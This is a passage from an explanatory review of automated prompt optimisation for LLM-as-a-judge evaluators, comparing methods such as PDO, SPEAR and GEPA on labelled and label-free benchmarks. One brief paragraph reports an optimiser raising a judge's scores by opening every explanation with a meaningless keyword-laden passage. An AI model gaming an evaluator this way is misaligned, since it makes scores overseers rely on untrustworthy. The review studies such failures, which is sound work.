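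Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 reasoning tasks, using Llama 3.3 70B in every role. PDO had the highest accuracy on 13 of them, compared with SPO, two standard reasoning prompts and no prompt. Its lead was large on a few tasks, such as keeping track of seven swapped objects (64.1%, with 54.3% for the next best), but often only one or two points. On identifying the type of error in a translation, one of the tasks closest to judging, PDO reached 68.1%, slightly below the 69.8% with no prompt, a drop that a search without labels can't detect.

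PDO's results depended on the evaluator. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama picked the correct one 89% of the time on the object-tracking task but only 59% on a task about geometric shapes, where guessing would give 50%. PDO's winner on the shapes task scored 59.8%. When Wu and colleagues used labels only to choose the final prompt from the same pool, the score was 71.2%, so the search had already produced a much better prompt that the evaluator had not selected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer 87% of the time on the shapes task, and PDO found better prompts with it as the evaluator.

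*UPA* includes an independent run of PDO on SPO's five benchmarks. PDO averaged 67.5 and scored 67.9 on LIAR, while SPO averaged 66.3 with GPT-4o as the reviser. UPA's own search averaged 69.3. The search ends with a tournament among the five best candidates, because a prompt can win often before then just by having a weak parent. Skipping the tournament and choosing the prompt with the highest win rate against its parent lowered the average to 64.7.

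### Twenty examples and ten raters

Wu and colleagues also tested PDO on MS MARCO, a set of real search questions with answers written by people. Llama guided the prompt search and also gave the final scores, from 1 to 5, so the winning prompt might have scored well only with Llama as the judge. To check this, they had four other models score the same outputs. PDO beat SPO under all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 points, compared with 0.18 under Llama.

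Ten graduate students then compared PDO's and SPO's outputs on 20 examples, without knowing which method had produced which output. On average, 87% of the students preferred the output that Llama had scored higher.

This is enough to rule out that Llama's scores were random, but not to give a precise rate, because the 200 votes cover only 20 examples and the ten votes on each mostly repeat the same information. Depending on how the votes were spread, the standard error could be as high as 7.5 percentage points, which would put the true rate anywhere above about 72%. The check also included only five examples from each of four question types, too few to show whether Llama was unreliable on one of them.

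All 20 examples were cases in which Llama had given the two outputs different scores, so the check can't reveal differences that people would notice but Llama would miss. Llama was also given the human-written answers when it produced these scores, but not when it compared prompts during the search. The students therefore checked only the final scoring, not the label-free comparisons used to choose the prompt.

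### Consistent and wrong

The circularity is more direct for the shop's judge. If the evaluator is the same model as the judge and hasn't been given the shop's policy, it will probably rank passing the late kettle refund above failing it, and the search will then reject a candidate prompt that correctly adds the 30-day limit.

A search can also reward consistency directly by scoring a prompt higher when the judge repeats its verdicts. For example, a judge might grade 100 answers twice, and the reviser might add the sentence "Any reply that gives customers what they ask for solves their problem."

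| Answers | Reviewers' label | Judge with seed prompt | Judge with new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ordinary good replies | Pass | Always passes | Always passes |
| 10 correct refusals | Pass | Always fails | Always fails |
| 8 replies with wrong facts | Fail | Always passes | Always passes |
| 12 promises that policy forbids | Fail | Passes half the time | Always passes |
| **Agreement between the two runs** | | **94%** | **100%** |
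| **Agreement with the reviewers** | | **76%** | **70%** |

With the seed prompt, the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on the forbidden promises and was right about them half the time. The new sentence made it consistently wrong about them. Self-agreement rose by six points, accuracy fell by six, and kappa fell from 0.19 to −0.15. A sentence telling the judge to fail such promises would also have raised self-agreement to 100%, but with accuracy at 82%, so a score based on consistency can't distinguish the two prompts.

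Real judges can also be consistent without agreeing with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each, on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34, although the human raters correlated at 0.97 with one another. Llama, the more consistent model, was also further from the human scores, by an average of 27.7 points compared with Qwen's 18.6. Both models are old, and stronger judges agree with people far more. But a developer can make a judge of any quality more consistent just by lowering its temperature. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

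Jia, Huang and colleagues at the software company Snowflake tuned judges for consistency on purpose. Their paper, *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), concerns judges that read the work logs of AI agents and look for faults in planning, tool use and reasoning. They used a search tool called OpenEvolve to rewrite two of the judge prompts, scoring each candidate on each log by

score = penalty factor / (1 + σ)

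where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores over five runs. The penalty factor is 1 if the judge's average score stays within 0.2 of a "ground truth" and falls to 0.5 if it moves by 0.5 or more. However, this ground truth is the judge's own average over ten runs with the starting prompt. Agreement between runs rose from 0.63 to 0.81 for one judge and from 0.54 to 0.74 for the other, on Krippendorff's alpha. The penalty prevents a rewrite from making the judge consistent by giving every log the same score. It also works against any rewrite that corrects a large, systematic error in the starting prompt.

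### Grading a judge with a second judge

In another part of the study, Jia and colleagues had human labels but used a model to apply them. Experts had marked the errors in each log, and a judge's output was a written critique, so something had to decide whether the critique had caught a given error. People did this for the handwritten judge prompts. For larger comparisons, a second judge, the meta-judge, took over. The two gradings of the same handwritten prompts can be compared on three criteria:

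| Criterion | Errors in the test set | Caught, according to people | Caught, according to the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 128 | 96.9% | 78.6% |
| Plan quality | 14 | 71.4% | 52.4% |
| Logical consistency | 140 | 82.9% | 83.6% |

Jia and colleagues describe the meta-judge as stricter than people, but it was not stricter on logical consistency. If it were equally strict on every criterion, its scores would still rank the judges correctly. But the gap varies from zero to 19 points, so a comparison between criteria could easily be wrong.

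They compared prompts only within a criterion and always with the meta-judge, which is fairer. Prompts rewritten by GEPA raised the share of errors caught from 52.4% to 76.2% on plan quality and from 83.6% to 88.8% on logical consistency. The gain on plan quality is between three and four errors out of 14, which is not much larger than the disagreement between the two ways of grading. The figures also count errors caught but not false alarms, so a prompt that made the judge flag more of everything would score well.

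Using the same grader throughout is fair only if its mistakes don't depend on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 did the judging, rewriting and grading here, so a rewritten prompt could lead to critiques phrased in a way that the same model readily accepts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which a judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser raised the score by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with the same meaningless passage full of them. Having people grade a sample of critiques from the old and new prompts would reveal such an effect.

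A second judge from another company is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the three models agreed much more (an alpha of 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09), but each model's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The human scores were so noisy that even a perfect judge couldn't have matched them closely. Still, the models evidently shared a standard that the annotators didn't, and agreement between two of them could have been mistaken for evidence that their scores were right.

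### A lenient and a strict judge

If a model supplies the score, its scoring tendencies may shape the prompt. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with open questions from Swiss law exams in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They rewrote the prompts of the models that answered the questions and left the judges' prompt unchanged. In the shop example, this would mean improving the chatbot's instructions and using the judge to score its answers.

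Four models answered the questions: two versions of Qwen3 and two of gpt-oss. Two judges graded the answers from 0 to 100, the more lenient Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3. For each answering model, Elganayni and colleagues ran ProTeGi once with each judge, for six rounds, keeping only the best prompt each time. The answering model also served as the reviser. It criticised answers that scored lower than under the benchmark's original prompt, using 60 questions, and another 240 questions decided which prompt survived. Both judges then graded every final prompt on 2,541 test questions. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points:

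| Answering model | Lenient judge, prompt tuned to it | Lenient judge, prompt tuned to strict judge | Strict judge, prompt tuned to it | Strict judge, prompt tuned to lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 2.31 | 3.40 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 1.00 | 2.79 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.21 | 4.72 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 5.77 | 5.97 | 12.06 |

For all four models, prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts tuned to the strict judge gained under the lenient one. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. The strict judge's feedback was mostly about material an answer should have left out, so the reviser added prohibitions and rules for single cases, such as which articles of the criminal code not to discuss in a defamation case. The lenient judge's feedback was more often about what was missing, which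 led to general advice on structuring a legal analysis.

The searches with the lenient judge may simply have found better prompts, since in seven of the eight comparisons in the table, the prompt tuned to the lenient judge did better whichever judge graded it. Each search ran only once, and if the choice of judge made no difference, the results for all four models would still favor the same judge's prompts one time in eight by chance. The labels "lenient" and "strict" are also relative, since the two judges' scores for gpt-oss-120b under the original prompt differed by little more than a point.

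Tuning the prompt to the lower of the two judges' scores did not solve the problem. For Qwen3-32B, the only model tested this way, the combined score rose by 0.79 points, but the resulting prompt gained 0.99 points under the lenient judge and lost 0.78 under the strict one.

It is less certain whether the answers became legally sounder. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than before, but all ten were also longer. Because these questions were chosen for their large gains, they can't be used to judge how a typical answer changed, and no lawyer graded a random sample.

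Despite these results, a lenient evaluator may not be the best choice for tuning a judge prompt. An exam answer can improve by covering more material, but a pass/fail judge has to reject some answers. A lenient evaluator might favour a prompt that passes too many, though nobody has tested this.

### When it is worth doing without labels

The best argument for label-free scoring is its low cost. A 15-cent search appeals to a developer who would otherwise have to pay experts for labels. For tasks such as creative writing, there may also be no correct answers to collect.

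Comparing two answers can also be easier than producing one. On the object-tracking task, Llama answered half the questions correctly without a prompt, but picked the correct answer 89% of the time when two prompts led to different answers. In seven of eight tests by Wu and colleagues, comparing outputs led to a better prompt than rating them one at a time and choosing the prompt with the highest average rating.

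A pass/fail judge gets little of this benefit, because choosing between "pass" and "fail" is no easier than giving the verdict. An evaluator could still compare the reasons behind two verdicts, as PDO does when two prompts give the same answer. Wu and colleagues found these comparisons less reliable, and the search often did better when it gave them less weight. Most comparisons between judge prompts would be of this kind. If two candidates differ on 10% of answers, the evaluator can compare only their reasons on the other 90%.

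A stronger evaluator helps more. Wu and colleagues suggest using an expensive model during the search and then running the finished prompt on a cheap one. The shop could also give the evaluator its refund policy, so it could recognise the correct verdict on the kettle. The strong model would then, in effect, be labelling the answers, and its mistakes would affect the judge prompt just as a reviewer's mistakes would.

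The main objection is that the search optimises for the evaluator's preferences. Wu and colleagues warn that PDO may favour a style that suits the evaluator. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that a judge without true labels can drift unnoticed towards rewarding fluent writing. The paper therefore derives its grading criteria from labelled examples. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, recommends keeping some evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised.

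A few labels can provide that evidence if the developer saves them for the final choice, as in the experiment on geometric shapes. The shop could use an evaluator given the policy to narrow its 36 candidates to five. It could then grade the 50 labelled selection answers with each of the five, which takes 250 judge runs instead of 1,800, plus the evaluator's comparisons. The final choice would still depend on the reviewers' labels.

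## When rewriting makes the judge more accurate

Rewriting the prompt has made some judges much more accurate, measured against human labels, and left others unchanged or worse. Five conditions might explain the difference. Rewriting should help most if the seed prompt omits a rule the judge could apply, its errors form patterns, the feedback explains why a verdict was wrong, the reviser is strong enough, and the judge still agrees with people less than people agree with one another. Few experiments change just one of these conditions, so much of the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

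### LinkedIn's tests on industrial judges

The most detailed results for judge prompts come from SPEAR, the LinkedIn method whose reviser writes code. Lu and colleagues gave the reviser, GPT-5.4, four tools that it can use in any order to run the judge on labelled examples, execute Python code on the results, replace the prompt, or stop. Its code can count how often the judge confuses one label with another, or group the errors by a phrase they share. A rollback rule preserves the best prompt so far.

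The judge is GPT-4o, and its 13 tasks come from three LinkedIn products. Ten concern a hiring assistant that turns a recruiter's notes into fields such as job location. Two concern whether a chat assistant searched its memory properly, and one concerns whether a suggested job-search filter is helpful. Lu and colleagues compare SPEAR with other methods on five of the 13. On three hiring tasks, they ran each method seven times and averaged the kappas:

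| Hiring task | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job location | 0.483 ± 0.044 | 0.260 ± 0.033 | 0.159 ± 0.019 |
| Employment type | 0.562 ± 0.067 | 0.461 ± 0.042 | −0.047 ± 0.035 |
| Unsound inference | 0.900 ± 0.013 | 0.873 ± 0.016 | 0.640 ± 0.009 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. SPEAR's lead over GEPA is about four standard errors on job location, but only a little over one on each of the other two tasks. TextGrad was at a disadvantage because it used the weaker GPT-4o as its reviser. In single runs where all three methods used GPT-5.4 as the reviser, SPEAR reached a kappa of 0.857 on one of the memory tasks, compared with 0.359 for TextGrad, 0.291 for GEPA and 0.202 for the seed prompt. On the search filters, SPEAR's F1 was 0.815, against 0.748 for the seed.

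All these scores come from the selection examples, so they are probably too high. To check for overfitting, Lu and colleagues split the 130 selection examples for the hiring tasks into a development half and a test half, and ran the final prompts on each. On employment type, SPEAR's prompt had a kappa of 0.820 on the development half and 0.377 on the test half, while GEPA's had 0.480 and 0.691. On job location, SPEAR's kappa fell from 0.845 to 0.594 but stayed well above GEPA's 0.173. Lu and colleagues also count unsound inference as a win for SPEAR on the test half, but in their table TextGrad scored 1.000 and SPEAR 0.979.

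Lu and colleagues attribute the gap on employment type to the small number of examples, and they may be right. They describe rerunning existing prompts rather than searching for new ones. If the original search had used both halves to choose those prompts, neither half was unseen data, and the gap mainly shows how much kappa can differ between two groups of 65 examples. The check therefore can't establish whether SPEAR overfitted.

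The evidence from Banking77 is cleaner. This public dataset tests classification rather than grading: a model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. Lu and colleagues started every method from the same prompt and scored the results on about 231 examples that no method had used. The starting prompt had a kappa of 0.791. Over three runs, SPEAR averaged 0.927, GEPA 0.816 and an instruction-only version of MIPRO 0.753. SPEAR's worst run (0.899) beat GEPA's best (0.833). GEPA's gain over the starting prompt is small enough that it could be due to chance.

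### Rules missing from the seed prompt

On job location, the seed prompt's kappa was 0.035, barely better than guessing. In one successful run, the reviser read LinkedIn's policy document, grouped the errors by the location the hiring assistant had written, and found that phrases such as "within commutable distance" dominated. It then checked whether the recruiter had named a base city. It found that human labelers had passed some constraints that make no geographical sense, such as commuting distance to "US/EMEA", contrary to the written rule. In its next prompt, the reviser told the judge to accept only locations the recruiter had stated and to fail invalid commuting constraints. That rewrite raised kappa from 0.574 to 0.712, and the run ended at 0.76.

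The paper doesn't explain how a rule that fails these constraints could improve agreement with labels that pass them. Most of the gain may come from requiring the recruiter to have stated the location. The discovery was still useful because it gave LinkedIn a specific conflict for a person to settle.

Judges very similar to the shop's appear in the work of Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. They work at Nubank, a financial company that uses judges to check an AI agent answering questions about card delivery. Three analysts labelled each example pass or fail and explained their decisions. GEPA, with GPT-5.1 as the reviser, then rewrote brief starter prompts for GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows accuracy on test examples that the search hadn't used:

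| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Always choosing the commoner label | Starter prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Checking the customer's input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking card delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The best-supported gain is 15 points on delivery data, with about 245 test examples. The starter prompt was barely more accurate on this data than always choosing the more common label, so it had probably left out most of what the analysts were looking for. The 20-point gain on customer input represents five or six more correct answers in a test set of about 27, and the gain on conciseness represents about two more in 74. The starting accuracy of 78% for card reissues is doubtful, because the paper also reports that GPT-4.1-mini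 gave every example in this task the same label under the starter prompt, which would put its accuracy near 50%.

A prompt written by an expert leaves less to add. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, had models classify sentences from rulings of the German Federal Constitutional Court. The models decide, for example, whether a sentence supports a reading of a statute and whether the argument rests on the statute's wording, context, history or purpose. GEPA started from expert prompts that already contained definitions and worked examples, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro served as the reviser for all four models. The table gives the average F1 over seven yes/no tasks:

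| Model | Expert's prompt | GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 79.2 |

The average gain over the four models is less than one point, but results varied by task. On arguments from history, all four models improved, by between 5 and 13 points. On arguments from context, three of the four got worse, one of them by almost 16 points. Each of these two tasks had only 120 test examples, 30 of them positive, and a single annotator labelled everything. The search also had only 40 feedback examples and 40 selection examples per task. GEPA tuned the prompts for accuracy, although the study reports F1, so it could have selected prompts that miss some of the rarer positive cases. An expert prompt is evidently hard to beat on average with so few labels, but it may still handle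 one criterion poorly.

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, varied the seed prompt directly. Models scored student essays, compared their scores and reasons with human scores, and rewrote the rubric over ten rounds. The search used 100 essays for feedback and 100 for selection. One seed was the official guide for human graders, the second was a simplified version of it, and the third was a single sentence asking for a rating based on the response's content. The results are in quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

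| Seed rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official guide | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified guide | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The one-sentence seed gained most on both sets of essays and ended highest, which fits the idea that rewriting supplies missing rules. However, the official ASAP guide still gained 0.20, even though it was already detailed. A guide can describe good writing fully without showing how strict the human graders were. The rewritten rubrics added conditions of the form "if the essay has this feature, give this score", which may have brought the model's use of the scale closer to the graders'.

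A poor seed prompt also makes any method look better. *ESPO* (2026), which diagnoses groups of errors, started every search from a deliberately weak prompt, which in one task told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. The average score rose from 31.1% to 74.7%, but part of that gain came from removing bad advice that a careful developer wouldn't have written. The shop's one-line seed is bare but not misleading. A fair test would also include a prompt that someone had spent an hour writing from the shop's policy.

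If one reply is more accurate and another is more polite, a rubric that lists both qualities without ranking them doesn't determine which reply is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that better reasoning helps a judge apply a rubric but can't resolve a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Human labels can reveal which quality the graders put first, and a reviser can then add that ranking to the rubric. Even a complete rule may not be enough, because graders also differ on how accurate or polite a reply is. When the researchers replaced each rater's criterion scores with the average of their peers' scores, disagreement with the raters' own choices rose from 0.6% to 28.8% of 2,707 comparisons.

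### Errors that form a pattern

A missing rule is easier to find if it causes many similar errors. In one of LinkedIn's memory tasks, the judge chooses among five labels, such as "partly missing tool" and "no missing tools". The seed prompt didn't distinguish the labels clearly, and the judge assigned the most common label to most of the rare cases. SPEAR's reviser tabulated the human labels against the judge's verdicts, found the pair of labels that the judge confused most, read a few examples and rewrote their definitions. It then did the same for the next pair. After four such rewrites, kappa had risen from about 0.20 to 0.95, and it finished at 0.976.

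This was the best of five runs, but the lowest still reached 0.86. The final figures are probably too high, because the selection set had only 50 examples and the reviser could see the label and verdict for each. Even so, the gain is far larger than chance alone could produce.

Lu and colleagues tested what the code contributed by removing parts of the method one at a time. The first three columns are judging tasks, and the last two are public reasoning tasks:

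| Version | Job location (kappa) | Memory search (kappa) | Search filters (F1) | Logical deduction (accuracy) | Causal judgement (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 0.035 | 0.202 | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.638 |
| Full SPEAR | 0.407 | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.952 | 0.766 |
| No code | 0.059 | 0.206 | 0.774 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| No code, but all feedback results as text | 0.311 | 0.222 | 0.795 | 0.952 | 0.670 |
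| Same tools in a fixed order | 0.140 | 0.684 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o as reviser | 0.024 | 0.220 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.723 |

Without code, the reviser gained almost nothing on job location or memory search. Giving it all the results as text restored most of the gain on job location, where one rule covered many of the errors. This did not work on memory search, where the reviser had to count confusions among five labels. These results support the idea that patterns in the errors matter if the reviser can find them.

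A ready-made table of confusions is apparently not enough. When Lu and colleagues replaced the code with two fixed tools, one for confusions and one for scores by group, kappa was only 0.226 on memory search and 0.276 on job location. Perhaps the reviser also needed to pick out the examples behind each confusion and follow up on what it found. General coding ability also wasn't enough. An agent with the same model and tools but only a brief generic prompt averaged 0.183 on job location over three runs, against SPEAR's 0.444. SPEAR instead instructs its reviser to go through every error, save its notes, and illustrate each rule with a case it covers and a case it doesn't.

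Each version in the table ran only once, and scores on job location vary widely from run to run. Another version that skipped the compulsory first evaluation scored 0.575 on job location, higher than the full method. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore not convincing, though the losses on memory search are large enough to be.

A reviser also can't find a pattern if it can't take in enough errors. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran into this problem with judges of AI-generated images: the reviser tended to write worse prompts when it was shown more of the original images at once. Their method, BLPO, has a model describe each image in words. It tries several prompts for these descriptions and keeps the one that leads to the best new judge prompt. The reviser, OpenAI's o3, then reads descriptions of up to ten misjudged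 images in each of five rounds.

| Judge and method | Unsafe images | Match between image and text | Human preference (1 to 5) | Naturalness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, seed | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| ProTeGi with original images | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| TextGrad | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| BLPO | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Scout, seed | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
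| ProTeGi with original images | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| TextGrad | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| BLPO | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The figures are F1 scores. BLPO had or tied for the highest score in every column. But other methods often came close, and on unsafe images OPRO raised Llama 4 Scout to 0.81 without BLPO's descriptions, so much of the improvement over the seed prompt came from rewriting in general. The judges improved a lot on safety, where a prompt can list what counts as unsafe. On preference and naturalness, they remained far from the human scores even with the best prompts.

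### Feedback that explains the error

Nubank's reviser received the analysts' written explanations, and its judges improved. But Gupta and colleagues didn't run the same search without the explanations, so their results don't show how much the explanations helped. The tutoring project of He and colleagues is better evidence, because accuracy rose only when the reviser had the experts' input.

Examples of errors are useful even without explanations. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, used the small model Qwen3.5-9B both to do the tasks and to rewrite the prompts, and compared nine ways of giving it evidence. Showing it only failures raised the average test score across five datasets the most, by 8.0 points. Showing it no examples raised the score by 1.4 points, although this version was the quickest to find rewrites that beat the prompt they came from.

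Taking away the human labels as well removes the most important information. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. The judges then agreed with one another more than after edits to other parts of the rubric, but their judgments came no closer to those of the human annotators. The shop could get the same result if it defined "solves the customer's problem" more precisely but didn't mention the refund policy.

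The developer could measure how much the reviewers' written reasons help by running the search several times with the reasons and several times without, using the same labelled examples.

### Room below human agreement

A judge that already matches people closely has little to gain from rewriting its prompt. SPEAR's results fit this. Its lead over GEPA was only 0.027 on unsound inference, where GEPA already averaged 0.873, but 0.223 on job location, where GEPA averaged 0.260 and the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.74. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for five models from 2024. Rewriting the instructions hardly affected accuracy on sorting requests to a digital assistant into three types, which the models already did very well. It helped more on open-ended tasks such as answering questions about a product.

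*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to measure how much room a judge has left to improve. It takes three human labels for each example and replaces one with the judge's verdict. The judge passes if agreement among the three labels falls by no more than a small margin. In tests covering 18 models and 20 datasets, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard step-by-step prompt. With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, 95 passed and more than half still failed. Better prompting therefore helped in some cases, though picking the best of five after seeing the results exaggerates the improvement.

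Rewriting the prompt may not help even when a judge has room to improve. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B to score answers to medical cases. On cases about managing a patient's treatment, the judge agreed with physicians 72% of the time, while the physicians agreed with one another 95% of the time. Rewriting the prompt with GEPA lowered the judge's agreement to 63% and had inconsistent results on the other tasks. Making small changes to the model's weights, using the same scored examples, raised agreement on all five tasks by 4 to 15 points.

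So the examples contained information the judge could learn but rewriting failed to put into the prompt. Physicians may share a sense of how much credit an incomplete answer deserves without being able to state it as a rule, and a reviser would also find it hard to put into words. If the shop's prompts stop improving while the judge is still well below human agreement, adjusting the weights of an open model is worth trying.

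The widest recent comparison of models, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), had eight models solve chess puzzles rather than judge. It ran six optimisation methods three times on each model, except for one method that doesn't work with one of the models, making 141 runs in all. Gemini 3.5 Flash revised the prompt for every method that needed a reviser. Each model started from the same short prompt and was tested on 559 new puzzles.

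| Model | Starting accuracy | Highest average after optimisation | Statistically significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | No improvement | No |
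| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | No |

All eight models had plenty of room to improve, but the weakest and the two strongest didn't clearly do so, so starting accuracy was a poor guide to which models would benefit. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite made the largest gain with prompts made up mostly of worked examples. GEPA's longer instructions raised the same model's accuracy by only 0.7 points. The significance tests are lenient because Lesort and colleagues didn't correct them for the 47 combinations they tested. Even so, 14 combinations showed significant results, and chance alone would produce about two.

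Chess puzzles have fixed answers, and a model may know the right rule but be unable to calculate the moves. A judge that has learned the 30-day limit only has to compare two dates. The chess results show that the same search can help one model and not another, but they don't predict which judges will improve.

### Correcting the format or the judgement

Some large gains come from making the answer readable to the program that scores it. SPEAR averaged 93.8% on seven public reasoning tasks, compared with 62.8% for GEPA and 33.1% for the seed prompts. On three of the seven, the seed prompt asked for answers in a format the scoring program couldn't match. For example, in the logical deduction task the scoring program accepted only a letter from A to E, so the seed prompt scored zero whatever the model concluded. SPEAR corrected the format in one rewrite, and accuracy rose to 95.2%. SPEAR's average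 lead over GEPA was 68 points on the three tasks with mismatched formats, but only 3.3 points on the other four. On a set of school maths problems where the seed prompt already used the right format, accuracy stayed at 96.5%.

GEPA can raise scores in the same way. Giummarra and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of a DeepSeek model on a maths benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to write only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched exactly. The gain is useful to anyone who runs the benchmark, but much of it doesn't come from better mathematics.

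The shop's judge could have the same problem if it writes "Pass, with reservations" when the program accepts only "Pass" or "Fail". Suppose that on the 100 test answers, the seed prompt produces 76 correct verdicts and 8 unreadable ones, while the new prompt produces 84 correct verdicts and no unreadable ones. If six of the eight answers that had unreadable verdicts now get correct ones, the format can account for six of the eight additional correct verdicts. The other two come from changes to verdicts the program could already read.

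Fixing the output format before the search is simpler. Many model providers let developers restrict the output to a list of allowed answers. Ringe used this feature where it was available, which may be one reason the gains over the expert prompts were so small. Banking77 is the best evidence that rewriting can also improve the classification itself. Its seed prompt already had a kappa of 0.791, and most of the remaining errors were between similar categories, such as a card's arrival and its estimated delivery date.

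### Whether a model can revise its own judge prompt

A model can improve its own judge prompt, but the available comparisons suggest that a stronger reviser usually does better. The evidence is thin because few experiments change only the reviser, and the main one for judge prompts is a set of single runs by Lu and colleagues. When GPT-4o revised the seed prompts for its own judging, kappa barely changed, going from 0.035 to 0.024 on job location and from 0.202 to 0.220 on memory search. When GPT-5.4 revised them instead, kappa reached 0.407 on job location and 1.000 on memory search.

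GPT-4o may have failed at SPEAR's code-based analysis rather than at writing grading rules. GPT-4.1, a model of intermediate strength, produced part of the improvement. On the seven reasoning tasks, SPEAR averaged 75.7% with GPT-4.1 as the reviser and 93.8% with GPT-5.4, although much of the gain on those tasks came from correcting the output format.

Two comparisons on tasks other than judging also favoured stronger rewriters. In *P^2O* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B and the much stronger Kimi-K2 each rewrote prompts for Qwen3-4B, using the same hard maths problems. Kimi-K2's prompts averaged 24.4% on the development problems, and Qwen's own averaged 16.2%. The search optimised for these same problems, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompts would work on new ones. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* also found that its method worked better with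 stronger rewriters. But a rival method did better when the rewriter was a smaller model, so the advantage of a strong rewriter depends partly on how difficult the method's rewriting task is.

The essay-scoring study is the best evidence for self-revision on a judging task, because each of its five models rewrote its own rubric. Four improved on ASAP and two on TOEFL11. Qwen3.5-9B gained up to 8 points with its own rewrites in Zhou and Cheng's tests. The models in Chen's propose-and-select audit also wrote their own prompts. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained nothing by revising the expert prompts for German court rulings, and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing in the study by Krazius and colleagues. None of these studies tested the same judge with a stronger reviser, so they show only that self-revision sometimes works.

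Self-revision seems most promising when the seed prompt is short and the labels reveal a criterion the model can already apply. The reviser's absolute ability may matter more than whether it is stronger than the judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and one of the strongest models of late 2026 might revise its own judge prompt very well, but these studies didn't test this.

The shop can test whether a stronger reviser helps its own judge. The developer would run the search several times with the judge's model as the reviser and several times with a stronger model, using the same seed prompt, labelled examples and number of candidates. The developer would then use the selection set to pick one winning prompt for each reviser, and the judge would grade the test set with each prompt. With 100 test answers, only a difference of about nine points or more would be clear. If the difference is smaller,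 the developer can choose the reviser based on cost.

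## Detecting and limiting overfitting to a small labelled set

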